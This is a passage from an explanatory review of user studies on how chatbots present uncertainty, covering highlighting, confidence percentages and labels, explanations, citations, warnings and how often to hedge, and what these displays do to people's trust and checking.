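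Shading may have raised agreement because it made the unshaded words look safe. But the probability a model assigns to a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give similar probabilities to "often" and "usually", where the choice makes little difference, and then give a high probability to the wrong dose. Some participants found that the shading directed their attention to what needed checking, but others called it "visual noise".

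Highlighting may help more if it predicts what the reader will need to change. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that programmers using AI code suggestions finished faster when the code they were most likely to edit was highlighted. Highlighting words to which the model had assigned low probability gave no benefit compared with no highlighting. However, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people reject more right answers as well as accept fewer wrong ones.

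### When a diagram replaces a search

In the medical experiment, people who saw the diagram searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to check the answer instead of looking for outside evidence. One participant who saw the diagram gave this reason for not checking elsewhere: "the AI tool to summarize all key information".

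The drop in searches may not be a serious flaw, because much of it may have come from questions where a search wasn't needed. People who saw the diagram searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong, so on wrong answers they searched about as often as people without a display did on average. They also followed fewer links, but the paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is unclear.

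The selective searching did not help people reject wrong answers. They accepted 51.9% of them, almost the same as people with no display. Part of the reason may be that searching was not very effective for these questions. A cue to check is of limited use when people can't judge what they find. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

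The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of marking smaller parts of an answer. The three displays differed in their graphics and in the methods used to estimate uncertainty, and the diagram also laid out arguments for and against the main claim. People may have searched less because they had more to read, regardless of the uncertainty figures. The design was meant to reflect practice, where each level of detail usually comes with its own method.

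### Percentages, labels and phrases

Designers also have to choose how to present a chatbot's confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight chatbot users, who wanted to see confidence but interpreted it differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

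The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only icons for sources. The rest saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a phrase next to source icons, such as "Plant experts agree".

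People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers too.

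People trusted text labels and source icons slightly more than percentages. That doesn't make them better, because the experiment showed both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so no format helped people tell which answers were right. The formats may also have conveyed different levels of confidence. A reader could take "low confidence" to mean a 60% chance of being right, but "30%" is harder to interpret so optimistically.

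Once people learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer significantly affected their trust. In the groups with a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. A wrong answer with high confidence caused an especially large drop. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution when they state confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but it could also lead people to reject good advice, as participants did in Li and colleagues' city-photo experiment when the AI was underconfident.

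The study measured impressions of a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer. Several of the researchers then worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The researchers write that confidence indicators seemed to have less effect on medical questions, where people say they most want them. People did trust the medical answers less, but the effect of stated confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

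### Explaining why the model is unsure

A chatbot could also say why it is unsure, for example because two sources conflict. This would give the reader something to investigate, which "60% confident" does not. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in a fact-checking task. They varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether its verdict was correct. Participants who were not professional fact-checkers judged the claims and the AI's verdicts, and could easily open the evidence behind them.

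People used the evidence in every version of the task. They opened it less often when the AI explained itself in words, but went back to it when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which also includes this experiment, reports that neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI depended on whether the AI explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or gave no explanation.

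Checking the evidence when an explanation looks weak is sensible, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict, and readers who find it convincing have less reason to check. Explaining why the model is unsure may be safer than explaining its verdict because it tells readers about a problem instead of arguing for an answer, but these results don't show that people responded differently to the two kinds of explanation.

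Participants tried to work out how reliable each source was, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. When two sources conflict, readers want to know who they are, even if the explanation of the conflict is good.

### Does a warning make people check?

Some evidence suggests that people check more when a chatbot expresses doubt. One participant in the medical experiment said that when the bar showed about 50%, "I had to really dig to try and fact check the response." In other cases, people seemed to rely on the information about uncertainty instead of checking, as with the diagram of claims or the interviewee who thought that a confident chatbot had already verified its answer. The difference may arise because readers can judge a diagram or an explanation without leaving the page, but have to look elsewhere when they get only a short hedge.

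Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for the same behaviour in real conversations. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, and had a language model classify the messages. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. In 28.7% of those, the user disputed the answer or questioned it, for example by asking for its source.

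Users were more likely to question or dispute an answer that contained a hedge, and they leaned slightly towards questioning it. This was clearest in requests for technical help. But the study can't show that hedges caused the questions, because a difficult topic may make both the chatbot and the user less sure. It also misses users who left the conversation to search the web. And it counts asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" as checking, even though that chatbot may have made the mistake.

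In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, also part of *When Should I Trust This?*, 94.7% said they sometimes verified answers, and only 14 people said they always did. Users mostly looked for more information online, read the chatbot's sources or checked what other people had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common methods. A display of confidence would therefore have to fit into most users' existing habit of sometimes looking for outside evidence.

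Sources fit that habit better than a percentage does. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which people who checked a chatbot's sources became better at telling when to rely on its answers, but still accepted some wrong ones. Many people never open the links. Interviewees said checking took too much effort when they were in a hurry, and preferred to see the relevant passage quoted next to the claim. This would also make it easier to notice when a source doesn't support the claim.

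A phrase such as "according to studies" can also make an answer sound well supported without giving the reader anything to check. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the relevant answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address in the text. Some platforms show sources outside the text, so the second figure understates how often users could find a source.

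### What assistants show now

The most common display in 2026 is a general warning that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe such notices as ubiquitous on the major platforms. Citations and links are also common. Warren and colleagues name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, but warn that such links can misrepresent the source or lead to one that doesn't exist. Some participants in the medical experiment found broken links in the AI's answers and took them as a sign that the answers might be wrong too.

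A general warning can make people more cautious. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that statements about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But an identical notice under every answer can't help people decide which answers to check. It may also add little to what they already know. In the medical experiment, many people who saw no uncertainty display still checked the AI's answers because they knew from experience that chatbots make mistakes. Nearly all of these participants had a university degree, however, and other users may be less sceptical.

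### Hedging too often

A chatbot that hedges in nearly every answer has much the same problem as a general warning. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reader checks only the answers that contain a hedge:

| Where the chatbot hedges | Answers to check | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0 |
| Most answers | 90 | 19 (21%) | 1 |
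| The answers it is least sure of | 30 | 15 (50%) | 5 |

If the chatbot hedges in 90 answers, a hedged answer is hardly more likely to be wrong than an average one, and the reader has to check 71 right answers to find 19 wrong ones. If it hedges in 30, half of the hedged answers are wrong, but five wrong answers go unmarked. Which is better depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed mistake would do. A reader with time for only 30 checks would find about six of the 20 mistakes if every answer had a hedge, and 15 if only those 30 did.

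Selective hedging works only if the chatbot's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the AI's own uncertainty was a poor guide. A chatbot with the same problem would pick the wrong 30 answers to hedge, and readers would trust the other 70 too much.

It also isn't clear whether people stop noticing hedges that appear too often. The experiments were too short to show this, since people saw one screenshot in the study of labels and percentages, eight answers in the medical experiment and about two dozen in the study of belief change. In the belief-change study, people moved slightly further towards the AI's view as the session went on, so they had not begun to ignore its answers. But they received no feedback, so they couldn't learn whether the hedged answers were less reliable than the others. Like the participants in Li and Steyvers's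 dot experiment, chatbot users who check enough answers might learn how reliable a particular chatbot's hedges are. If hedged answers turned out to be wrong no more often than the others, users would have good reason to ignore the hedges.
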